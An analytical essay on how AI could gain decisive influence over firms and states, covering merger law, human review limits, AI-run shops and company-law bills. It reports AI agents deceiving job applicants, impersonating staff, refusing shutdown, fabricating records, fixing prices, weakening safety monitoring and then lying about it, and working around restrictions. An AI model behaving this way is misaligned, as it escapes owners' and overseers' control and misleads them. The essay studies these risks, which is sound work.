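# How AI Could Come to Dominate Companies and Governments

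## What it would mean for AI to dominate a firm or a state

Artificial intelligence would dominate a company or a government if software, or the few people who control it, determined what the organisation did and nobody else could reverse it. This is a hypothesis about the future, although parts of it are already visible in ordinary offices. Such domination could happen without force, for example if a board came to sign whatever its planning software proposed, or if a ministry could no longer pay pensions without one supplier's model.

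Researchers discuss AI dominance under several names, including "loss of control", "power concentration" and "gradual disempowerment" (the loss of human influence as AI replaces people step by step). These terms overlap and their definitions differ, so it helps to start from merger law, where officials have long had to decide who really controls a company.

### Decisive influence

To review large mergers, competition authorities must know when one firm has gained control of another. The EU's Merger Regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2004) defines control as "the possibility of exercising decisive influence" on a firm, through rights, contracts or any other means. Global Legal Post's *European Union*, a guide to current merger law, explains this as the ability to impose or block strategic decisions. According to the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), the relevant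 decisions are those on senior appointments (above all the chief executive), business operations, annual budgets and strategic investments.

The European Commission's *Commission Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice* (2008), its guidance on the regulation, adds several points that also apply to software. Officials must show that someone could really use the influence, but not that anyone has. The US Treasury's *§ 800.208*, a rule on foreign investment, likewise counts power "whether or not exercised". Under the Notice, the formal holder of the rights may be a front for someone else. A passive party can acquire control that nobody meant to give it, for instance when another shareholder leaves. Economic dependence can also amount to control, but only in exceptional circumstances, such as when a very important long-term supply agreement is combined with structural links between the firms. Simple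 outsourcing and temporary arrangements do not amount to control. In one hotel case, the Commission accepted 10 to 15 years as long enough but rejected three.

Merger law always looks for a person or a company that holds control, and software is neither, so the definition has to change for AI. An AI system has decisive influence when its outputs settle what an organisation does and the people formally in charge cannot reverse them without losses they would refuse to accept. Those losses are the hard part to assess. Someone willing to accept enough loss can switch off almost anything, so the test depends on how much the managers or ministers would lose and whether they would really accept it.

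Klarna, a payments company, used AI heavily without the AI gaining decisive influence over the company. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Klarna gave much of its customer service to an assistant built by OpenAI. The assistant handled a reported 2.3 million conversations in its first month, and Klarna said it did the work of 700 human agents. Then service got worse, especially on unusual cases. The chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. The reversal was embarrassing and presumably expensive, but the company could afford it.

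### Four questions

Four questions separate decisive influence from mere use:

1. Who decides in practice?
2. Can anyone override the system?
3. What would it cost to stop or replace it?
4. Whose aims do the decisions serve?

An AI system decides in practice if officials adopt nearly all its recommendations without reading the file, even if the organisation chart names the officials as the decision-makers. Frequent agreement alone is weak evidence of this, because officials should often agree with a good system. What they do when the system is wrong is more informative. To override the system, meaning to reverse a decision it has made or recommended, a person needs legal authority, time, and enough information to notice the mistake. To stop using the system, the organisation would have to pay for a replacement licence and for staff it no longer employs, and go through months of bad service.

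An AI system would dominate a firm or a state if it made decisions, nobody could practically overrule it, and removing it would do too much damage. A lift controller makes decisions without supervision, but it does not dominate a building because the manager can replace it within weeks. Nor does an electricity grid dominate a country that cannot do without it, because the grid does not set the country's policies. A system that met all three conditions might still be doing exactly what its owners want, so its aims are a separate question.

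### Rule by AI and rule by those who control it

AI systems might steer an organisation towards ends that no person chose, or a few people might gain power because they control the AI. People often confuse these two outcomes.

An organization can end up pursuing ends that no one chose, even without a scheming AI. Chin and colleagues describe planning software tuned to revenue growth, cost reduction and market share, which are easy to measure. A company that keeps adopting the goals such software suggests can drift away from what its owners value, even if no single decision is clearly wrong. In a more dramatic version, the AI is misaligned, meaning its goals conflict with the intentions of its developers or users, and it resists correction.

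People could rule through AI even when the technology works perfectly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that AI can shift power between people and institutions "without acting independently". At the extreme, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), almost all global power could end up with a single country, company or even person. Such control may be hidden through a secret loyalty, which is an AI system's concealed disposition to serve one person or group over its apparent users. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says leaders inside AI projects are the most likely to plant one.

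AI that dominates an institution might pursue ends that nobody chose, or it might serve a would-be autocrat who owns it. The two look the same to a clerk who takes instructions from a screen, but they need different remedies. More obedient AI is a defence against ends that nobody chose, but not against the autocrat, and it may be just what he needs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes both power concentration and overdependence as "systemic" risks, which it describes as threats that no single actor intended. That description fits overdependence well but fits a deliberate grab for power badly, though the paper acknowledges that its categories overlap.

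Chin and colleagues argue that people can also lose control without any AI gaining it, and give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. Similarly, an office that handles one information request easily may fail when a thousand arrive at once. Such failures would be serious, but they would not count as domination because no AI would be in control.

### Who steers firms and states now

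In a firm, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive and approve the budget. Managers turn plans into instructions, and courts enforce contracts and the directors' duties. The European Commission considers shareholders to have control as long as they decide the board's composition, even if rules restrict who may sit on it. In a state, voters choose the government, officials carry out its policies, and courts can annul the officials' actions. The armed forces and police obey orders but occasionally refuse them.

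AI could replace a person at almost any of these points. In a firm, it could replace the employee who settles a claim, the manager who assigns the work, the analyst who drafts the strategy, or the adviser who tells a fund how to vote its shares. In a state, it could replace the official who rules on a benefit, the aide who drafts a bill, the clerk who prepares a judgment, or the soldier. Junior positions matter more than they seem to, because a board or a cabinet knows the organisation mainly through reports that other people write. Chin and colleagues would let AI set lower-level goals, which people can check quickly, but keep it in an advisory role on strategy, where mistakes take years to show. That is sensible, but if nobody can check the AI's advice, it may still determine the strategy.

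An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, payments or code. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the research, judged that agents could not operate on their own for long, but that the length of task they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. As of December 2026, however, agents working alone or in large teams often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also do things that nobody asked for. During a test at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, agents got onto the internet and spent days hacking into another company's servers.

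### Why review gives way

The usual safeguard is a person who checks the system's decisions. Suppose a firm's software makes 10,000 decisions a day, such as refunds or credit limits, and a proper check takes five minutes. Checking every decision would take about 833 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 104 people on eight-hour days. A firm that bought the software to save on staff is unlikely to hire them. Two people could check only about 2% of the decisions.

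Sampling does help the firm estimate its error rate. If one decision in a hundred is wrong, the two reviewers will find about two errors a day, enough for a decent estimate after a month. But the other 98 errors still go out every day, and a single disastrous decision has only a one-in-fifty chance of being reviewed. The firm could cut the check to thirty seconds so that ten or eleven people could look at everything, but a reviewer who has time to see that a form is complete will rarely have time to see that it is wrong. Or the firm could send its reviewers only the doubtful cases, but it would then need something to pick those out, probably more software.

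The arithmetic also depends on reviewers checking the machine's output, but they may accept it unchecked, a tendency called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. The stakes in such a task are low, and the bias seems to vary with how accountable people are for the result, so a loan officer who has to explain her mistakes may do better.

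A human reviewer may not catch a problem in an AI system's work. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea launched a "Tank Day" promotion for a tumbler on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that a generative AI tool had allegedly produced. The company ended up firing its chief executive, even though it had enough reviewers for one campaign. According to Chin and colleagues, seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, but some signed off without opening the attachments and none mentioned the massacre. The slogan was reportedly added later and never submitted for approval, so even a diligent reviewer could have missed it.

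### Four routes to decisive influence

Delegation means giving a system the power to decide, in law or in practice. A statute or a company's articles can do this openly. Probably more often, nobody explicitly decides to delegate. For example, the share of the system's recommendations that people check might fall from 10% to 2%, and reviewers might stop opening attachments, until the recommendations are in practice final decisions. Competition encourages this, because a firm that checks everything is slower than a rival that does not.

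A user depends on a system when stopping or replacing it would cause more difficulty than the user will accept. Lost skill is part of that difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower three months after AI support was introduced. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) raises the same concern about a whole society, which could become so reliant on AI that people can no longer collectively decide to shut it off.

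Concentration is the share of a market or a capability that a few suppliers hold. When it is high, many organisations depend on the same supplier and are exposed to the same faults. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts either has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail.

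Seizure is the deliberate taking of power by a small group. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and AI could remove that need. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a dictator whose automated army and police follow every order and suppress uprisings.

One route can lead into another. An insurer might delegate its claims to software, let its assessors go, and find two years later that nobody on the staff can do the work. If only a handful of suppliers sell a good enough system, they can set terms for the whole industry, and whoever controls one of them has influence over many firms, perhaps over ministries too. None of these steps is automatic. Klarna reversed course after delegating, and a rival supplier can break a dependence if switching is cheap. The sequence can also run in reverse. A group that has already taken power has good reason to delegate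 widely to software that follows its orders, since human staff might resign in protest.

### What researchers mean by losing control

Most research on the subject uses the phrase "loss of control", which has no settled meaning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and does not require the loss to be lasting. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found no agreed definition in the literature and proposes grading cases by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to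 interrupt the harm).

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them ("set and get goals"). Under this definition, a claim about control has to specify who is in control and at what level. A minister may lose control of how her department handles individual claims but keep control of its budget, and a supplier may be firmly in control while its customers are not. The definition is very broad, since it counts even a farmer's inability to cook as a lack of control, but it suits firms and states better than definitions built around a single runaway model.

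Humans can lose control of AI actively or passively. In active loss of control, AI systems work against human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or resisting shutdown. In passive loss, people hand over important decisions, out of competitive pressure or trust, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to supervise. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes drift and dependency accumulating slowly, and according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually.

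Most systematic evidence, however, concerns active loss of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". The label describes the quality and direction of evidence from models available up to mid-2025, not the probability of losing control. They excluded passive and delegated loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* chapter on loss of control also covers only active scenarios, and Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment as too uncertain. A company or a ministry can therefore learn very little about delegation or dependence from the "weakly plausible" rating. Evidence on those has to come from organisations that have already handed decisions to software.

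## AI agents that manage businesses: Project Vend, Andon Market and the AI laboratories

In the spring of 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let one of them run a small snack shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Its partner was Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses. Andon Labs has since opened a boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, both with AI managers. The AI laboratories have also begun to delegate their own work to their models.

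### A shop in an office

The shop consisted of a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, which staff nicknamed Claudius, was a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7. It was told that it was the "owner" of a vending machine, that it should make a profit and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder. It could search the web, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, an office messaging service. It also kept notes on things like cash flow, because the shop's full history was more text than the model could process at once.

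Part of the business was simulated. Claudius had an email tool for contacting wholesalers and requesting physical help at an hourly rate, but it could not send real emails. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and its employees came by to fill the fridge. The payments and customers were real. The customers were Anthropic staff, who immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave.

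Claudius did some of the job well. It quickly found two suppliers when someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, and it refused orders for sensitive items. But the shop lost money, largely because Claudius gave in to customers too easily. Employees talked it into discount codes, which other customers then used to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. An employee's joke request for a tungsten cube had set off a craze. Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

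It also missed easy profits. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind, though the six-pack costs $15 online in the US. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. An employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

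Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too quick to grant requests, and also blamed poor tools and memory. Poor memory could explain the relapse into discounts at least as well as helpfulness does, since a manager without a reliable record of its own policy will have trouble sticking to it. An AI manager in a real shop had the same trouble a year later.

On 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee named Sarah, who did not exist. When a real employee objected, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It then recorded in its notes a meeting with Anthropic's security team at which it supposedly learned that the episode was an April Fool's joke, but no such meeting took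 place. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode. The false records mattered little in a snack shop, but a board that relied on such notes to understand its company would be seriously misled.

Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius. It still thought AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon", because most of the failures looked fixable and an AI manager would, in some cases, only have to match a person's performance at a lower cost.

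### Seymour Cash

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025), the report on the second phase, describes a better business. Claudius now ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It had software for tracking customers and orders, an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item, and a web browser for comparing suppliers. It could also create payment links to collect money before placing an order. Anthropic still gave it no way to pay for things, so that a human checked every purchase.

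Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash. It held the title of chief executive, set sales targets and required Claudius to report back. Two of its rules were that it had to approve all financial decisions and that no price could have a margin below 50%. The number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved.

Seymour Cash was less strict than those figures suggest. It refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to be lenient with a customer, but it approved about eight times as many, which implies more than 800 approvals. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the entire sale, whereas a discount costs only part of it. The chief executive's bookkeeping was also unreliable. In one message it set a quarterly target of $15,000, reported revenue of $2,649.20 so far, and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25,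 about $64 too little. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

Even so, the shop's money-losing weeks largely disappeared, and it expanded to New York and London. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedure. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before answering. This led to higher prices and longer waits, but Claudius could keep the promises it made. Better tools and firmer instructions also helped. A third agent, Clothius, took over custom T-shirts and other merchandise, and Anthropic thinks it succeeded partly because its role was clearly separate. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have made money in spite of Seymour Cash.

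This is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, because Anthropic changed the models, tools, instructions and management in overlapping steps, and the employees gradually got bored of haggling, which would have helped whoever ran the shop. The verdict on Seymour Cash is still worth taking seriously, because a firm that cannot afford enough human reviewers will be tempted to have one AI check another. Seymour Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, and a supervisor like that will approve many of the mistakes it is supposed to catch.

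Claudius and Seymour Cash also tended to exceed their powers. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius, which had no authority to hire anyone, offered an employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, it announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive. People stepped in each time, and no great harm was done. The set-up fared worse without friendly colleagues. When Anthropic gave Claudius to the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom for testing, the journalists persuaded it to give away snacks and even a PlayStation 5, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Andon Market opens in San Francisco* recounts.

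### A boutique with an AI manager

Andon Labs describes its goal on Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* page as "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop", and calls the safety that comes from human oversight "a mirage". In April 2026 it opened a proper shop, Andon Market, in Cow Hollow, an upscale district of San Francisco. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the company signed a three-year lease and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and instructions to open a store and make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could therefore spend money directly, unlike Claudius. It watches the shop through security cameras and deals with people by email and telephone.

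Luna chose the brand, the stock and the prices, and commissioned a muralist. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reported that the store had no price tags, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles.

Luna posted job listings, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' launch post, explains that Luna withheld this when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring. Nobody had asked it to deceive applicants. *An AI built a boutique with $100,000* reports that the scheduling went wrong on the opening weekend and no one turned up to work.

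The workers' legal employer is Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, the company wrote in its launch post that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", and added "for now". Andon Labs also owns the shop, although Andon Market's website calls Luna the "Owner". In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna first said that it owned the business and later that Andon Labs fully owned it. It also said that a union would bargain with it, which is doubtful because Andon Labs employs the staff.

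Luna's description of its own powers is therefore weak evidence, but the powers it describes are fairly modest. It told Sherwood News that it handled daily business and asked a "board" at Andon Labs to approve major decisions, such as large purchases or changes to opening hours. It also said that the board sometimes wanted it to decide more, and that one member had criticised it for deferring too much and told it to do the analysis and decide for itself. If that is accurate, Andon Labs was giving Luna more authority because it thought Luna was too cautious about matters such as pricing and stock.

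The most publicised decision came in August 2026, when Luna was reported to have fired an employee. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months before but lost track of it. Stan recounts that Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no further action. Andon Labs eventually asked it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* adds that Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

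It is hard to call this a dismissal by AI, because Andon Labs raised the problem, steered the review and took the final step. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the company, said a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose in the shop except to market Andon Labs. The company does gain from headlines about an AI boss, which is a reason to look closely at what the AI did and what the company did.

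Perhaps the most useful account comes from Felix Carson, a clerk at the shop. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes him telling *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside "an AI that has a checklist". Luna tracks deliveries and writes to vendors. Carson sometimes ignores its instructions to check something in the back because he would have to leave the sales floor unattended. It has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. He still calls Luna a "decent manager" and likes its flexibility about time off. Carson can override Luna because he can see the floor and knows when an instruction is silly, an advantage that an official who knows a case only through the software's summary would lack.

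The shop has not made a profit. According to an SFGATE reporter, the original $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 by mid-September 2026, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. The reporter, the only customer at the time, had to buy a soda from Luna by telephone even though Carson was standing at the counter. If the balance kept falling at that rate, the money would run out in the spring of 2027, about two years before the lease ends, although the early spending presumably included the cost of fitting out the shop. Andon Labs regards the shop as an experiment and may accept the losses.

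If Andon Labs closed Andon Market, it would lose some rent and publicity, but the rest of the company would be intact. Much larger firms have also found AI systems easy enough to drop. *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Starbucks scrapped an AI system for counting stock after nine months in which it had miscounted supplies and slowed down baristas. But we can probably learn little about dependence from systems that worked badly. Companies will be unable to give up the systems that worked well enough for them to dismiss the people who used to do the job.

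### Mona, Vendo and newer models

The Stockholm café opened in mid-April 2026 under an agent named Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. By early May it had taken more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 left of its original budget, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Some of the money went on odd supplies. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) relays that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until staff pointed out that they would probably explode. Mona also bought 6,000 napkins. The baristas displayed such purchases to customers on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

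More seriously, Mona emailed the alcohol licensing office in the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would respond faster to a human name. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, staff told it to stop, but it did the same thing again under a different colleague's name. It may have treated the order as applying only to the first name, or lost track of it, as Luna lost track of its attendance policy. Either way, an organisation that can overrule an agent's individual decisions but cannot stop it from repeating them has less control than its managers may suppose.

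In June 2026, Lichtenberg reports, Petersson told *Fortune* that AI agents were running real businesses without a single human decision-maker, and that the café had passed a Swedish labour inspection. He said AI was zero years away from replacing people in a vending machine company, about two years away at a company like Walmart, and perhaps five years away in health care. His claim about decision-makers is hard to reconcile with a board that approves major decisions and a dismissal that people carried out. He has a commercial interest in the forecasts because he sells the technology, though he has also watched it fail more closely than most people.

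Lichtenberg also describes a test in which about 25 *Fortune* journalists asked an Andon Labs agent, Vendo, to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo refused requests for firearms and marijuana, even when given a forged letter on hotel notepaper. But it could not keep up with dozens of requests at once. It lost track of several orders, wrongly recorded some items as bought, and ordered everything the night before the event. When one journalist asked it to shut itself down and hand control back to a human, it refused.

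The journalist was in effect a customer, and a shop assistant should not close the shop because a customer asks, so the refusal may be less ominous than it sounds. Vendo had also just been right to reject a forged claim of authority. The more important test is whether an agent stops when the people entitled to stop it give the order. An agent that resists every request to stop, including theirs, would pass the journalists' test for the wrong reason. Petersson responded to the refusal by joking about a self-preservation instinct.

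Newer models still have these problems. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and Andon Labs tested it on Vending-Bench, a simulation in which models run vending machine businesses. It underperformed, and in most runs it formed cartels to fix prices, according to Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*. Andon Labs nevertheless announced Pion in September 2026, a platform that lets other people hand a business over to agents with email, telephone and banking. Pion is a research preview with a waiting list, and its users will have to supply the human oversight that Andon Labs provided for Luna.

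### The chief executive's post

Some people in the industry expect AI systems to become chief executives. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the economist Tyler Cowen in a 2025 interview that it would be shameful if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. He was stating an ambition and gave no date. So far the title has gone to agents in experiments. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reported that Luna "effectively acts as the chief executive officer" of its shop, but Andon Labs remains the owner and the employer. Bills in Argentina and Delaware address whether an AI could legally hold such a post.

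Petersson expects top executives to keep their jobs but doubts that they will have many human colleagues. If he is right, a chief executive might become a figurehead who signs what her AI agents propose, or she might become much more powerful, with a staff of agents that never leak documents.

### Laboratories that delegate to their own product

The AI laboratories offer better evidence of where this leads than small shops do, because they have the best models and the most expertise in supervising them. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026), the company saw no significant speed-up in its overall AI progress as a result. The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory,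 was more positive, calling the use of AI to build better AI a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026).

The 88% figure shows that writing code is now separate from deciding what it should do. Roughly one change in eight needed no human steering or contribution. But "steer" could cover anything from a careful redesign to a one-line request, and the figure doesn't measure how often a person caught a mistake. If engineers describe the result they want and accept whatever passes the automated tests, they control the purpose of the code while knowing less and less about how it works. That may be fine for most code, but it would be worrying for the code that monitors the agents.

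OpenAI reported a version of that problem on 20 October 2026, when it described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

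Agents may overstep without any hostile intent, because an instruction to finish a job leaves many limits unstated. A caretaker told to clear a corridor knows that he may move the boxes but not take down the smoke alarm, even if nobody mentions the alarm. An agent has to infer such limits, and if its training rewarded finished tasks, it may treat whatever stands in the way as part of the task. Luna's silence towards job applicants and Mona's borrowed names fit this pattern. Both agents were given a goal and behaved as if they also had permission to take any step that would help.

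The OpenAI cases matter more than Mona's emails because the agents interfered with monitoring, which a company relies on to find out when it needs to override an agent. An agent that weakens monitoring, even for a harmless reason, makes its later decisions harder to reverse and so gains power that nobody granted it. The false denial makes this worse, because asking an agent what it did is the simplest check available. The agents did not gain decisive influence, since OpenAI found out and could act. But the cases show that the scope of a delegation can grow through the agent's own actions as well as through the laziness or haste of managers.

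On 9 October, Anthropic made a similar disclosure in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), reporting that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one case in July, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip went into the spam folder, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

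It is unclear how common such behaviour is. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many tasks the agents completed, and the companies can report only the cases they notice. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Such delays suggest that the companies do not notice or report every case promptly.

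The laboratories can still restrict their agents. After its review, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which presumably made some of them less realistic but did not stop the company from working. Taking agents off programming would disrupt a laboratory's work far more. People at DeepMind still contribute to most code changes, so they could probably go back to writing more of the code themselves, though this would be slow and would somewhat weaken the company's position against rivals. If a laboratory's engineers had stopped contributing to most changes, few of them might know the code well enough to take over.

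## Company law for firms run by AI: the Argentine and Delaware bills

When Luna, the AI manager of Andon Market, orders candles, Andon Labs owes the money. Software cannot hold a bank account or a lease, so an AI manager spends money that belongs to a person or a company. The owner can take that money back. In 2026, officials in Argentina and in the US state of Delaware proposed company forms designed for AI managers. The first version of Argentina's proposal made human shareholders optional.

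### Personhood and limited liability

Companies, like people, have legal personhood, which is the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A company's cash belongs to the company itself, and a customer it cheats can sue it. Limited liability is a further privilege that protects the owners. If the company cannot pay its debts, they lose what they invested, but creditors cannot take their homes. Most modern companies have both, but the law can grant one without the other. A Scottish partnership, for instance, is a legal person, but its partners must pay any debts it cannot.

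People who argue for AI companies mostly praise personhood, and their critics mostly object to limited liability, so the two sides often don't address each other's arguments. Personhood gives an injured customer something to sue, but limited liability restricts how much she can collect.

If an AI agent managed a company that nobody owned, the profits would accumulate under the agent's control. It could spend them on staff, lawyers or the computing power it runs on. Limited liability would make it more tempting to set up companies run by AI agents. An investor who can lose only $50,000 may let an agent try things that she would forbid if she had to pay for every mistake.

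### Bayern's company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that American law might already allow a company with no human members. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules in an operating agreement. A founder sets up an LLC as its only member and adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides. She transfers the computers that run the software and some money to the company, then resigns. If the company survives her departure, the software's decisions count as the company's, and nobody is left to overrule them.

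State laws commonly dissolve an LLC that has lost its last member, and one widely used model statute does so after 90 days. Bayern thought the founder could avoid this through the operating agreement, or by creating two companies that own each other so that neither ever lacks a member.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, replied that Bayern had misread the statutes and that courts would not accept the result. Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), accepted Bayern's argument and found it alarming. He expected companies run by AI to do best in crime, because there would be nobody to arrest. He also doubted that any one government could stop them, because companies can re-register where the rules are looser and governments compete to attract them.

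The idea has since moved from law journals into politics. John Nay, who runs the legal technology company Norm Ai, co-wrote a 2023 essay in *Science* arguing that the laws of several states do not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge. Even if that is right, a founder who put a lot of money into such a company would be risking it on an untested reading of the law, which is a reason to want a new one.

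### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government sent its bill to Congress in May 2026, as part of a replacement for the general companies law of 1972. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) describes a new category, the non-human corporation, which AI agents or robots would run. Such a corporation could hold assets and sign contracts. Officials promoted the plan alongside a low corporate tax rate and a promise not to regulate AI itself, hoping to attract technology investors to Buenos Aires.

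The bill still required humans in some roles. Its most autonomous format followed the model of a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which keeps its rules and votes in software on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Even a DAO would need a human legal representative for any act that required a person's signature. A human promoter would have unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation, and a human compliance officer would be compulsory wherever anti-money-laundering rules applied. A director who configured or supervised an AI system would remain responsible for what it did.

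These duties seem to provide little control once the company is running. The promoter is liable for obligations from the company's formation, and few of those may remain after three years. The representative could end up signing whatever the software decides. Most importantly, a company without shareholders has nobody with an owner's usual right to dismiss the manager, so only a court or a regulator could stop the company.

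Argentine senators seem to have had similar worries. The Senate committee took up the stalled bill again on 11 August (Ybarra, 2026, *El oficialismo saca del congelador el proyecto de ley de sociedades*). By 20 August, Patricia Bullrich, leader of the ruling bloc in the Senate, had announced that a responsible person would be compulsory. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) concludes that this rules out a fully automated company with no human participation.

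The change may not require a human to be responsible. According to El Día, the responsible party could be a natural or a legal person, and Bullrich wanted the board to include at least one legal person competent to control the automated systems. A legal person can be another company. But she also spoke of "responsables físicos", meaning human beings, so whether a company can fill the role will depend on the final wording. If it can, a founder might satisfy the rule with a shell that has no staff and little money. If only a human can, the non-human corporation becomes a fairly ordinary company that uses a lot of software. In late August the bill was still in the Senate's General Legislation Committee, with weeks of debate expected before any vote.

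### Harari against Milei

The historian Yuval Noah Harari, the plan's best-known critic, argued that it removes the accountable human from a company's decisions. President Javier Milei replied on 18 June in the Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). His main argument is that if AI firms are riskier than firms run by humans, the case for personhood is stronger, because victims need identifiable assets to claim against.

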